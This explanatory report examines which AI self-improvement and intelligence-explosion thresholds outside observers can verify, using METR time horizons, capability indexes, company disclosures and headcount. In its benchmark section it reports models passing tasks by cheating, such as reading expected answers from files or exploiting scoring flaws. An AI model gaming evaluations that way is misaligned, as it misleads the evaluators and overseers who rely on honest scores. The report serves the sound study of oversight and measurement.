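# Which AI Self-Improvement Thresholds Outside Observers Can Verify

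## What the thresholds are and what it takes to verify one

AI research here means AI research and development, the work of building and improving AI systems, including the engineering. Frontier AI companies now give much of that work to their own AI systems. In the mid-1960s, I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person would design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues use the phrase in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

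Many possible thresholds lie between everyday use of AI tools and that extreme. A self-improvement threshold is a stated level of AI capability, use or effect at which AI's contribution to AI research would change the pace or risk of progress. Several companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies, and outside researchers have proposed others. Companies hold much of the evidence on whether they have crossed a threshold.

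### How AI speeds up AI research

Building a better model takes many smaller steps. Researchers think of a change, write tests that would show whether it helps, write the code to try it at scale, look for bugs, and build the changes that work into a large training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's process in roughly these terms and adds that a failure at any step can delay the whole loop.

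*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the work between two jobs. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and assemble datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI appeared to help most with the engineering. One participant, a successful machine-learning researcher, said a model could complete well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. Another, at a frontier company, was using internal tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error.

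Models have also made some progress in choosing research ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases did so better than human experts.

The company can immediately use the improved model to help develop its successor, often before releasing it to the public. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which better systems act as a larger and faster research workforce that then produces better systems. They also list four frictions: easy discoveries run out, computing power for experiments and data for training may be scarce, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

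### Four kinds of threshold

The proposed thresholds measure quite different things.

- A capability score, which a model reaches on a test. Participants in the CSET workshop thought that a high degree of automation would probably require systems that reliably complete tasks of several months' human work. A tester could express that as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.
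- A role filled. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.
- A share of the work. Anthropic's figures, as Chan, Winter and colleagues relay them, put AI's share of the company's approved code at over 80% in May 2026. A line drawn at, say, 95% of code, or at half of all research work, would be a threshold of this kind.
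- A change in the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked forecasters in 2025 how likely it was that "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert answered 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

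"Self-sustaining acceleration" is a stronger claim than any of these. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only if AI would keep speeding up AI progress even if computing power, human staff and every other outside input stopped growing. A company could cross a threshold of each of the four kinds while its progress still depended on buying more chips and hiring more people every year.

### Capability, use, uplift and acceleration

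A high score doesn't show that a company is making fast progress, but these two kinds of threshold are easy to confuse. A made-up case shows the mistake.

Suppose a new model gets a near-perfect score on a coding test. If the company has not yet approved it for use on internal code, nobody uses it and research goes on as before. Suppose instead that the company approves it and half the research teams start using it. A typical project used to take ten weeks, four of them spent writing code and six waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. The model cuts the coding time to two weeks. An engineer's uplift on coding, meaning how many times as much she gets done with AI as without it, is 2. But the project still takes eight weeks, so her team's uplift is only 1.25. Averaged over all teams, the company finishes about 1.125 times as many projects as before.

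In the same year the company also buys many chips, and its models start to improve 1.5 times as fast as they did the year before, so its acceleration is 1.5. If progress rises in proportion to the number of finished projects, AI raised the pace by about an eighth, and the rest of the increase came from the chips.

| Quantity | In the example | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Near-perfect coding score | Anyone able to test the model |
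| Use | Half the teams | The company |
| Uplift | 2 on coding, 1.25 for a team | The company, by timing work or asking staff |
| Acceleration | 1.5 | Anyone who tracks scores, once the models are out |
| AI-attributable acceleration | About 1.125 | Nobody directly; an estimate needs the company's data |

The real evidence suggests the same, though without such neat numbers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ability to automate research from actual automation, because slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing the work even after AI could match them at equal cost. They also expect research output to rise less than productivity on human tasks, because labour is only one input. They cite an estimate that puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. OpenAI, which has an interest in showing progress, says its overall pace of research probably won't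 rise as fast as its measures of agent use. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down.

An outsider who sees only how fast a developer is progressing cannot tell whether a feedback loop is driving that progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a model in which a developer with more productive researchers advances faster whether or not each improvement amplifies the next.

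### Four questions for an outside observer

An outside observer is anyone whom the developer does not employ. The term takes in the public, academics and governments, and also evaluators whom the developer lets in. Whether such a person can verify a threshold turns on four questions:

1. Does the threshold have a definition precise enough for someone to find it crossed or not crossed?
2. What access does measuring it need: public data, the released model, company data, or staff?
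3. Could the developer select, bias or withhold the evidence?
4. How long after the crossing would outsiders know?

Thresholds based on test scores are the most precise. Given an agreed set of tasks, a model either reaches a time horizon of 100 hours at an 80% success rate or it doesn't. Thresholds that describe the role AI plays are less precise, because people can disagree about what counts as a well-defined task or as human direction. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tries to define precisely when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A company reaches this threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The definition is exact, but no company is likely to do either of these things, so someone has to estimate both losses.

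Their other threshold, rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities, is more quantitative. To meet it, AI agents would have to be able to reach those capabilities quickly (within a year, for example), using less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. This threshold also describes what agents could do, so an observer could confirm it only by a dangerous experiment or by inference. Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but they acknowledge in a note that defining one precisely is tricky and leave that to future work.

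Most thresholds are difficult to verify because outsiders have limited access. Anyone can test a released model, but measuring the share of work done by AI requires the company's logs, and judging whether AI fills a role probably requires access to its staff as well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They name only two, the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power across activities, as feasible starting points for third parties working from public sources.

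The condition for self-sustaining acceleration shows how far public data can take an outsider. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort;
- how strongly capability responds to better algorithms;
- how strongly research effort responds to greater capability.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. Public estimates are about 1 for the return on research effort and about 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms. Capability here is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. With these estimates, research effort would have to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each extra point on the index for the product to reach 1.

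The authors have almost no direct evidence of the size of the actual rise. As a stand-in, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift, and compare it with the 16-point index gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of that period, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (1.09 to the sixteenth power is about 4). That is below 15%, and the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point is growing. A better estimate would require figures that only the companies have, such as the share of their research spending that goes on running AI models, for which the authors found no public data.

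Developers sometimes publish a conclusion without the data behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic report it reviews relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

This gives developers room to choose what outsiders see. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results for marketing and recruitment, and warn that they could omit weak ones or report them selectively. Chan and colleagues add that a company would have a reason to keep quiet about a result in which AI alone beat teams of humans and AI, because it could stir public fears about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. Figures can also mislead unintentionally, since staff who estimate their own uplift can be wrong.

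Verification is delayed by the time a crossing takes to leave a measurable trace and the time that trace takes to reach outside observers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues that a system can enter a self-amplifying regime before any acceleration is visible. Toner and colleagues classify benchmarks as potential leading indicators, because models can do a task before companies adopt them for it, and information about use inside companies as a trailing indicator. Changes in hiring and firing could appear last, since a company may sideline its researchers well before it dismisses them. The workshop report identified no benchmarks for generating research ideas or setting research strategy, and suggested that little data on such tasks might appear until shortly before full automation.

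Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking systems in internal use. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues still thought that substantial automation could occur without outsiders seeing it.

Reporting delays matter more when progress is faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that progress could be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research held up and no other bottleneck emerged. An observer whose information was three months old would then be missing about two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace. The calculation rests on limited data and a simplified model, but it suggests that a reporting schedule that is adequate now could become useless during the rapid progress it is meant to detect.

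### Why more data might not settle the matter

Even with full disclosure, the evidence would be hard to interpret. Toner and colleagues found that participants in a closed-door CSET workshop, who came from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society, often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Some pictured an "explosion", in which AI takes over a growing fraction of the work and the productivity gain climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold and far beyond. Others pictured a "fizzle", in which the same automation happens but yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early. Others applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that when some parts of a system speed up, the slow parts still limit the overall speed. Still others pictured an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires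 and AI cannot yet do.

A rising share of automated work is compatible with all of these, at least early on. Some observations would help to choose between them. For instance, if researchers kept having to take on new tasks that AI could not handle, that would be evidence for the expanding pie. But those who expected fast progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away results that didn't fit their view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected a plateau could see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame faulty software tools that would soon be improved. When AI took over more tasks, those who expected fast progress could see a trend that would continue, while those who expected a plateau could say that these tasks were unusually easy and that progress would stall after them.

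The report therefore concludes that it may be difficult to detect an extreme "intelligence explosion" scenario in advance or to rule one out. This is the judgement of one invited group, and it would be weaker if someone found a measurement on which the two camps made different predictions and both agreed beforehand to accept the result.

The workshop also found that outsiders' evidence came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Toner and colleagues give three reasons for this patchiness: companies often lack an incentive to spend much on collecting the information, some of it is commercially sensitive, and a company may share selectively to support a story that attracts investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published new figures since the report came out in January 2026, but disclosure is still voluntary. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include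 staff of both companies, described the coverage and reporting of key indicators as "incomplete and uneven".

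## Public benchmarks and METR's time horizon

Outsiders usually test released models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks yield a percentage, which gives little idea of how much work a model could take over and stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR's time horizon instead expresses capability in hours of human work, so it is the public measure closest to showing whether AI could do AI research.

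### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure, defined at a 50% success rate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The page *METR Time Horizons* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes how METR made the original estimates.

1. METR assembles tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. The first suite combined 66 short tasks with two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench.
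2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks against the clock. Their time becomes the length of the task.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times. It works through agent software, or a "scaffold", which lets it run commands, read the results and try again.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, and reads the horizon off the curve.

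The curve is a logistic regression. With natural logarithms, it has the form

log-odds of success = k × (log H − log t)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which puts the 80% horizon at H divided by 4^(1/k).

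A hypothetical model with H = 16 hours and k = 2/3 has an 80% horizon of 2 hours, an eighth of the headline figure. The same curve predicts 94% success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on 128-hour tasks, even if the suite contains no task that long.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans; the model itself may take minutes. On the original suite, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February 2026.

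Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims made for language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on a 50% success rate does not address reliability at all and covers only software development. He is right that the 50% bar is a problem for interpreting the length of the time horizon. In research, how much this matters depends on how hard the results are to check. An engineer whose tests catch a failure can simply run the model again, but a scientist who gets a wrong reading of an experiment from the model may not notice for weeks. The choice of bar matters less for the trend, since horizons at 80% success have grown at a similar rate from a much lower base.

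Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the more basic complaint that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of people METR timed is small and biased. METR concedes much of the point about tasks in its own paper: a program scores all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. A uniform error in the human times would do limited harm. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, the true horizons would be half those reported, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it would look like progress on the chart.

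### Choices that move the number

METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is more than 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the pace that more recent estimates suggest, the interval covers about 15 months of progress. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

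This saturation got worse with the next models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its estimates, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026 and treated anything above 16 hours as unreliable on that suite. Marcus points out that there was still plenty of room to measure time horizons at 80% success, and more at 95%. That helps a little, because testers can still rank models by how reliably they do day-long tasks, but they learn nothing about month-long ones.

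Changing the task suite also changes the estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and switched to new evaluation software, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring about the method, but the intervals are so wide that even substantial changes could fall within them.

Scoring can matter more than either. A model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

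Each way of handling a cheated run has a defect. Counting it as a failure lowers the horizon, though the model might have solved the task honestly had it tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such runs out gives a figure in between but may remove the tasks the model found hardest. The largest of METR's three figures is about 24 times the smallest, equivalent to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. If a regulator had set a threshold at a 50% horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it on two of the three figures and fallen far short on the third.

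Evaluators also choose the scaffold. METR used the same one for most models in its original study but modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Marcus thinks a lot of the recent advance comes from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that verify its output, rather than the model itself. That distinction matters less for self-improvement than for arguments about the nature of language models, because a company's researchers use the model and its tools together. An outsider with a generic scaffold could therefore underrate what the company has, and two outsiders with different scaffolds could honestly publish different scores for the same model.

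Contamination pushes scores the other way. If a benchmark's tasks or solutions get into a model's training data, the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Testers can guard against this by keeping tasks secret, but then other outsiders cannot rerun the test. A milder form of the problem can occur without a leak. AI companies have competed to beat one another's time horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. A company that trains hard on tasks resembling METR's will raise its score faster than its general ability.

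### The November 2026 update

METR addressed some of these problems with a new suite on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks far longer than those in the original, along with more open-ended ones. They state in the second half of the title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a time horizon of about a work week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Press accounts put the doubling time on the earlier chart at about four months. The difference is too small to count as a speed-up, particularly because METR changed the tasks in between.

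Timing several experts on the longer tasks, which take a week or a month, is slow and expensive, so most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This makes an error that grows with task length more likely, and that kind of error would distort the trend most. If the estimators put the longest tasks at twice their true length but got the short ones right, the newest models' time horizons would be overstated by up to one doubling, which is equivalent to three to four months of progress.

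METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

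Designing an evaluation is AI research, so this result bears more directly on self-improvement than a one-hour increase in the time horizon would. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But observers can't extrapolate a rate of progress from two verbal grades, and there are only a few such tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are harder to study "and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

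Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

A plausible reason for the split is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success, works best where a program can check the answer. Programs can check answers in coding and mathematics, but not the choice of a research direction, which may take months to judge and may still be disputed after that. We don't know how far the gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and the time horizon cannot measure this because METR built it from checkable tasks.

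Internal company figures suggest that benchmark performance carries over only partly, even to ordinary technical work. In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%. These figures would put the agents' 50% time horizon at a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's suite.

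Ramez Naam, an author and investor, draws a harsher conclusion from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He writes that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

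Part of that gap comes from whose working speed is used to measure task length. METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist in the field could be up to ten times faster. If company staff estimate how long a task would take one of their own specialists, correcting for the full tenfold difference would cut the gap to three or four times. Even then, an outsider who took a benchmark horizon as the length of research task that a company can hand over would overrate the company's automation, and would need company data to know by how much.

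### Capability indexes and what their slope shows

Any single benchmark eventually saturates. A capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by drawing on many benchmarks (37 in May 2026).

Epoch AI uses a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number a for how sharply scores rise with capability, and each AI model has a single capability C. The expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is the logistic function of a × (C − D), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from every score it has. The AI models need not all have taken the same benchmarks. A 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no informative test in common, because the older one fails every test that is hard for the newer one, but Epoch AI can still compare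 them through models from the years between.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets it by assigning fixed scores to chosen models, such as 130 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, repeats a claim that Anthropic set its own version of the index using a later edition of that model, which would have made all its scores slightly too high.

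The slope of the index is the number of points the best score rises each year. Naam notes that among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five points. If the best score rises 15 points a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2024, the horizon should double three times a year, or every four months. This matches the pace on METR's earlier chart, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the five-point rule comes from the same models.

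It is less clear whether a doubled slope means that progress has doubled. That claim needs a scale on which each point always marks the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always marks the same difference in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI capability, because every measure tracks something related to capability but not identical with it. For example, a model whose time horizon goes from 8 to 16 hours and then to 32 has made two equal steps if measured in doublings, but the second step is twice as large if measured in hours. The data don't show which measure is right. An outsider can still say that the index has begun to rise faster, as long as the claim is only about that index.

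The mix of benchmarks matters for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It finds no similar acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but only about a year of earlier data was available, which left little power to detect a change. Because companies have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics, Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

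Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates in the spring of 2026 placed Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's version the model looked like six months of progress in two. He guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, and that one had been converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. If so, the results differed partly because of the comparison group, since Anthropic had been behind the frontier and was catching up.

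Todd listed four possible causes for a model above trend:

- chance, or a company that had lagged drawing level;
- an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not repeat every time;
- general skills at long tasks, which would make horizons grow faster and faster;
- AI tools that had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive.

He thought the first two were the most plausible but could not rule out any of the four. Only the last would be the kind of feedback loop the thresholds concern, and all four could produce the same data point on the chart.

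### How soon outsiders could detect a doubled pace

To illustrate the delay, suppose the best released model has been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index, and the pace then doubles to 30. Suppose also that the error in each model's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that an outsider knows the old trend exactly.

| Months after the change | Gain at the old pace | Gain at the doubled pace | Excess | Excess divided by error |
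|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| 4.5 | 5.6 | 11.25 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.8 |

A common convention is to call a departure real when it exceeds twice the error, which is 4 points here. After three months the excess is 3.75 points, just below that threshold. The true excess passes 4 points a few days later, but a model tested then would have only an even chance of exceeding the threshold, because the error is equally likely to raise or lower its score. To have an 80% chance of detecting the departure from a single model, the outsider must wait about four and a half months.

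At that point, the outsider could announce only that one model lies above the trend. A single oversized training run would look the same. To tell a one-off jump from a faster pace, the outsider has to see the excess grow. Suppose one model appears four months after the change, 5 points above the old trend. After a one-off jump, the next model would also be about 5 points above, while at the doubled pace the excess would grow by 1.25 points a month. The difference between two scores has an error of about 2.8 points, so the excess must grow by nearly 6 points to stand out from the error, which takes another four and a half months. The outsider would therefore again have only even odds of detecting a doubled pace eight or nine months after it began. The wait would be shorter with more models in between, and longer with uncertainty about the old trend or when the change began.

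Smaller changes take far longer to detect. In May 2026, Todd guessed that AI assistance had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.2. If the baseline is 15 points a year, that speedup adds 3 points a year, so the excess would take 16 months to reach 4 points.

Events in early 2024 fit this picture. Epoch AI dates the current, faster trend to that time, and Todd finds it ironic that people were then saying the main method of training models was hitting a wall. The example also counts time only from a model's release. METR says that its limited capacity may delay a measurement after a release or lead it to skip a model, and companies use their models internally before outsiders can test them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could draw on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi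 concedes that the public models alone were compatible with one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

### What rerunning a benchmark can verify

An outsider can check a released model's published score in two ways. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so anyone can refit the curves, try a different rule for runs in which the model cheated, and see how much the time horizon changes. Anyone with the tasks, a scaffold and enough money can also rerun the model. A company that inflated its score on an open benchmark would risk exposure within weeks of release.

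Neither check verifies how long the tasks take humans. A sceptic who doubts that a task takes an expert 30 hours has to find experts and time them, and where METR has only estimated the length, there is no timing to repeat. The public therefore has to trust METR's figures for human times. METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies. The major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in return for help testing their models. METR therefore has less reason than the developer to present a model favourably, but it depends on the companies' goodwill for some of its work.

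A verified score shows only what a model can do, not whether developers use it or how much it helps them. A low score on a fair test can still be evidence against automation. That was the reasoning behind RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems that METR later included in its time-horizon suite.

Wijk, Lin and colleagues built *RE-Bench* as an early warning that AI agents might be able to automate research engineering. They gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research-engineering problems, each with a starting solution, a machine with one to six high-end AI chips and a way to score progress. They argue that if agents do significantly worse than experts under equal conditions, the agents probably cannot automate the experts' work. But an agent could match the experts on these problems and still fail at the job, because the problems are smaller than real research engineering,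 with clearer goals and quicker feedback.

### Benchmark scores as triggers

RE-Bench comes close to a threshold that a policy could adopt, which is to act when agents match experts. When Wijk and colleagues ran the test, the result depended on the time allowed. Their best agents, built on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Since then, models with a time horizon of a work week have very likely matched the experts at eight hours. A policy that used the eight-hour comparison would probably have been triggered by now, on problems that Wijk and colleagues describe as easier in important ways than the real work.

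The CSET workshop's threshold, reliable completion of tasks that take people several months, is more demanding, and released models have not reached it. Three months of work is about 13 work weeks, or 3.7 doublings beyond the horizon METR reported in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a little over a year of progress, and it would only bring models to a 50% success rate on such tasks, which is too low to count as reliable. METR would also need tasks of that length, and trusted figures for how long they take people, before anyone could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold.

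A trigger could instead be based on how fast an index rises, such as twice as fast as in some earlier period. The evidence from released models alone is ambiguous about whether the pace has recently doubled. Mythos may have been above trend, and it is still unclear which of the explanations Todd listed for it is correct. Policymakers who chose this trigger would have to fix the index, the baseline period and the set of models in advance. Otherwise a company could set off the trigger by catching up after falling behind, and observers might mistake a real change at a leading company for noise.

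Another possible threshold, suggested by METR's evaluation-design task, is the first time METR's staff choose to use an AI-designed evaluation in their own research. This would be stronger evidence of research ability than another doubling of the time horizon on checkable tasks. It would also be easy to date, but a few METR employees would decide whether it had happened, and another laboratory could not settle a dispute by rerunning the test. By METR's own grading, Opus 5.5 is already near this threshold.

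## Research output, headcount and spending seen from outside

To find out whether a company's research has changed, outsiders can look at what it produces in the ordinary course of business: papers, job adverts, accounts, and new models that match old ones with less computing power. A company has less reason to slant this evidence than a statement about automation, and it is legally liable for some of it. But all of it changes with budgets, prices, competition and secrecy as well as with automation. Chan and colleagues argue that such metrics are most useful in combination, since no single one tracks automation perfectly.

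### Papers and proofs

If AI did more of the research, each researcher should produce more results, and a company might publish more papers. It would also publish more if it hired more people or relaxed its rules on what staff may publish.

Companies also hold back the results that matter most here. A method that halves the cost of training is usually worth more to a company if it stays secret. Cunningham and colleagues encountered this secrecy when they looked for data. The basic public formula linking data and computing power to a model's error dates from 2022, the equivalent findings for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, and information on the computing power behind new models has been scarce since 2024. If AI made a company much better at finding such methods, the company would have more results to keep secret, and it could publish fewer papers on training even as its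 research sped up.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model that the public could not use (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Outsiders can check these proofs without relying on OpenAI, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI cautioned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

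The number of manuscripts is much weaker evidence about research productivity, because outsiders cannot check how many problems the model attempted, how much computing it used, or how much people helped by choosing problems, steering the work or discarding bad drafts. The computing for all 722 manuscripts would have cost $722,000 at $1,000 each, which is less than the annual pay of a small research team, but $722 million at $1 million each, which no company could afford for everyday research.

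A recent case in biology shows how easily outsiders can miss the human contribution to work credited to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching biological datasets and helped to identify an enzyme system, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile on an investor-research site. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The public heard about the group's contribution because the scientists worked elsewhere and could speak up, which is less likely to happen when all the contributors work for the company.

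A cryptographic proof could establish which model wrote a manuscript, but not how many drafts failed or who picked the problem. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic has no plans to deploy it.

Mathematics is also an imperfect guide to AI research, because its results are unusually easy to check. The manuscripts are relevant to self-improvement only if the skill that produced them also helps find better ways to train models.

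### Hiring and headcount

A company that automates research might hire fewer researchers, but it would also hire fewer if money ran short or if it decided to buy chips instead. A rise in hiring is just as hard to interpret, because automation could also increase headcount. If AI can write all the code but cannot choose which experiments to run, anyone who chooses well can direct far more work than before, so the company may hire as many such people as it can find.

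The mix of advertised jobs is probably more informative than the total. If AI took over engineering but not judgment, a company would probably advertise fewer posts for junior engineers relative to senior scientists. Adverts also appear before the hire, so they are an earlier sign than headcount. But one advert may cover thirty posts or none, and companies recruit many senior researchers privately.

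Most available figures are for total staff. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that headcount at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. They would like companies to report researchers separately from engineers, and senior staff separately from junior, because total headcount may not track the number of researchers.

Outsiders can now roughly estimate Anthropic's 2026 headcount. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* uses the prospectus to give revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the last 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before. Sacra's figures imply total revenue of about $35.3 billion for the 12 months to September 2026. Dividing total revenue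 by revenue per employee gives about 5,300 employees, or somewhat more by the end of the period if Anthropic based the ratio on its average headcount for the year.

The same calculation for the previous year requires a guess about the last quarter of 2024. Anthropic's revenue was $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was probably no higher than the quarterly average for the first half of 2025, about $0.6 billion. That puts revenue for the 12 months at $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion, and staff at roughly 1,800 to 2,200. Headcount therefore grew by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.9, in line with the earlier trend.

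By the end of that year, Claude was writing 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase, by the company's own count. Anthropic evidently kept hiring despite this heavy use of AI for coding. Its total headcount doesn't show whether it kept hiring researchers at the same rate, because a company whose revenue rises more than tenfold also needs people to sell, support and secure its products. Customers' demand for Claude could have produced the nearly fivefold rise in revenue per employee even if the researchers had worked exactly as before.

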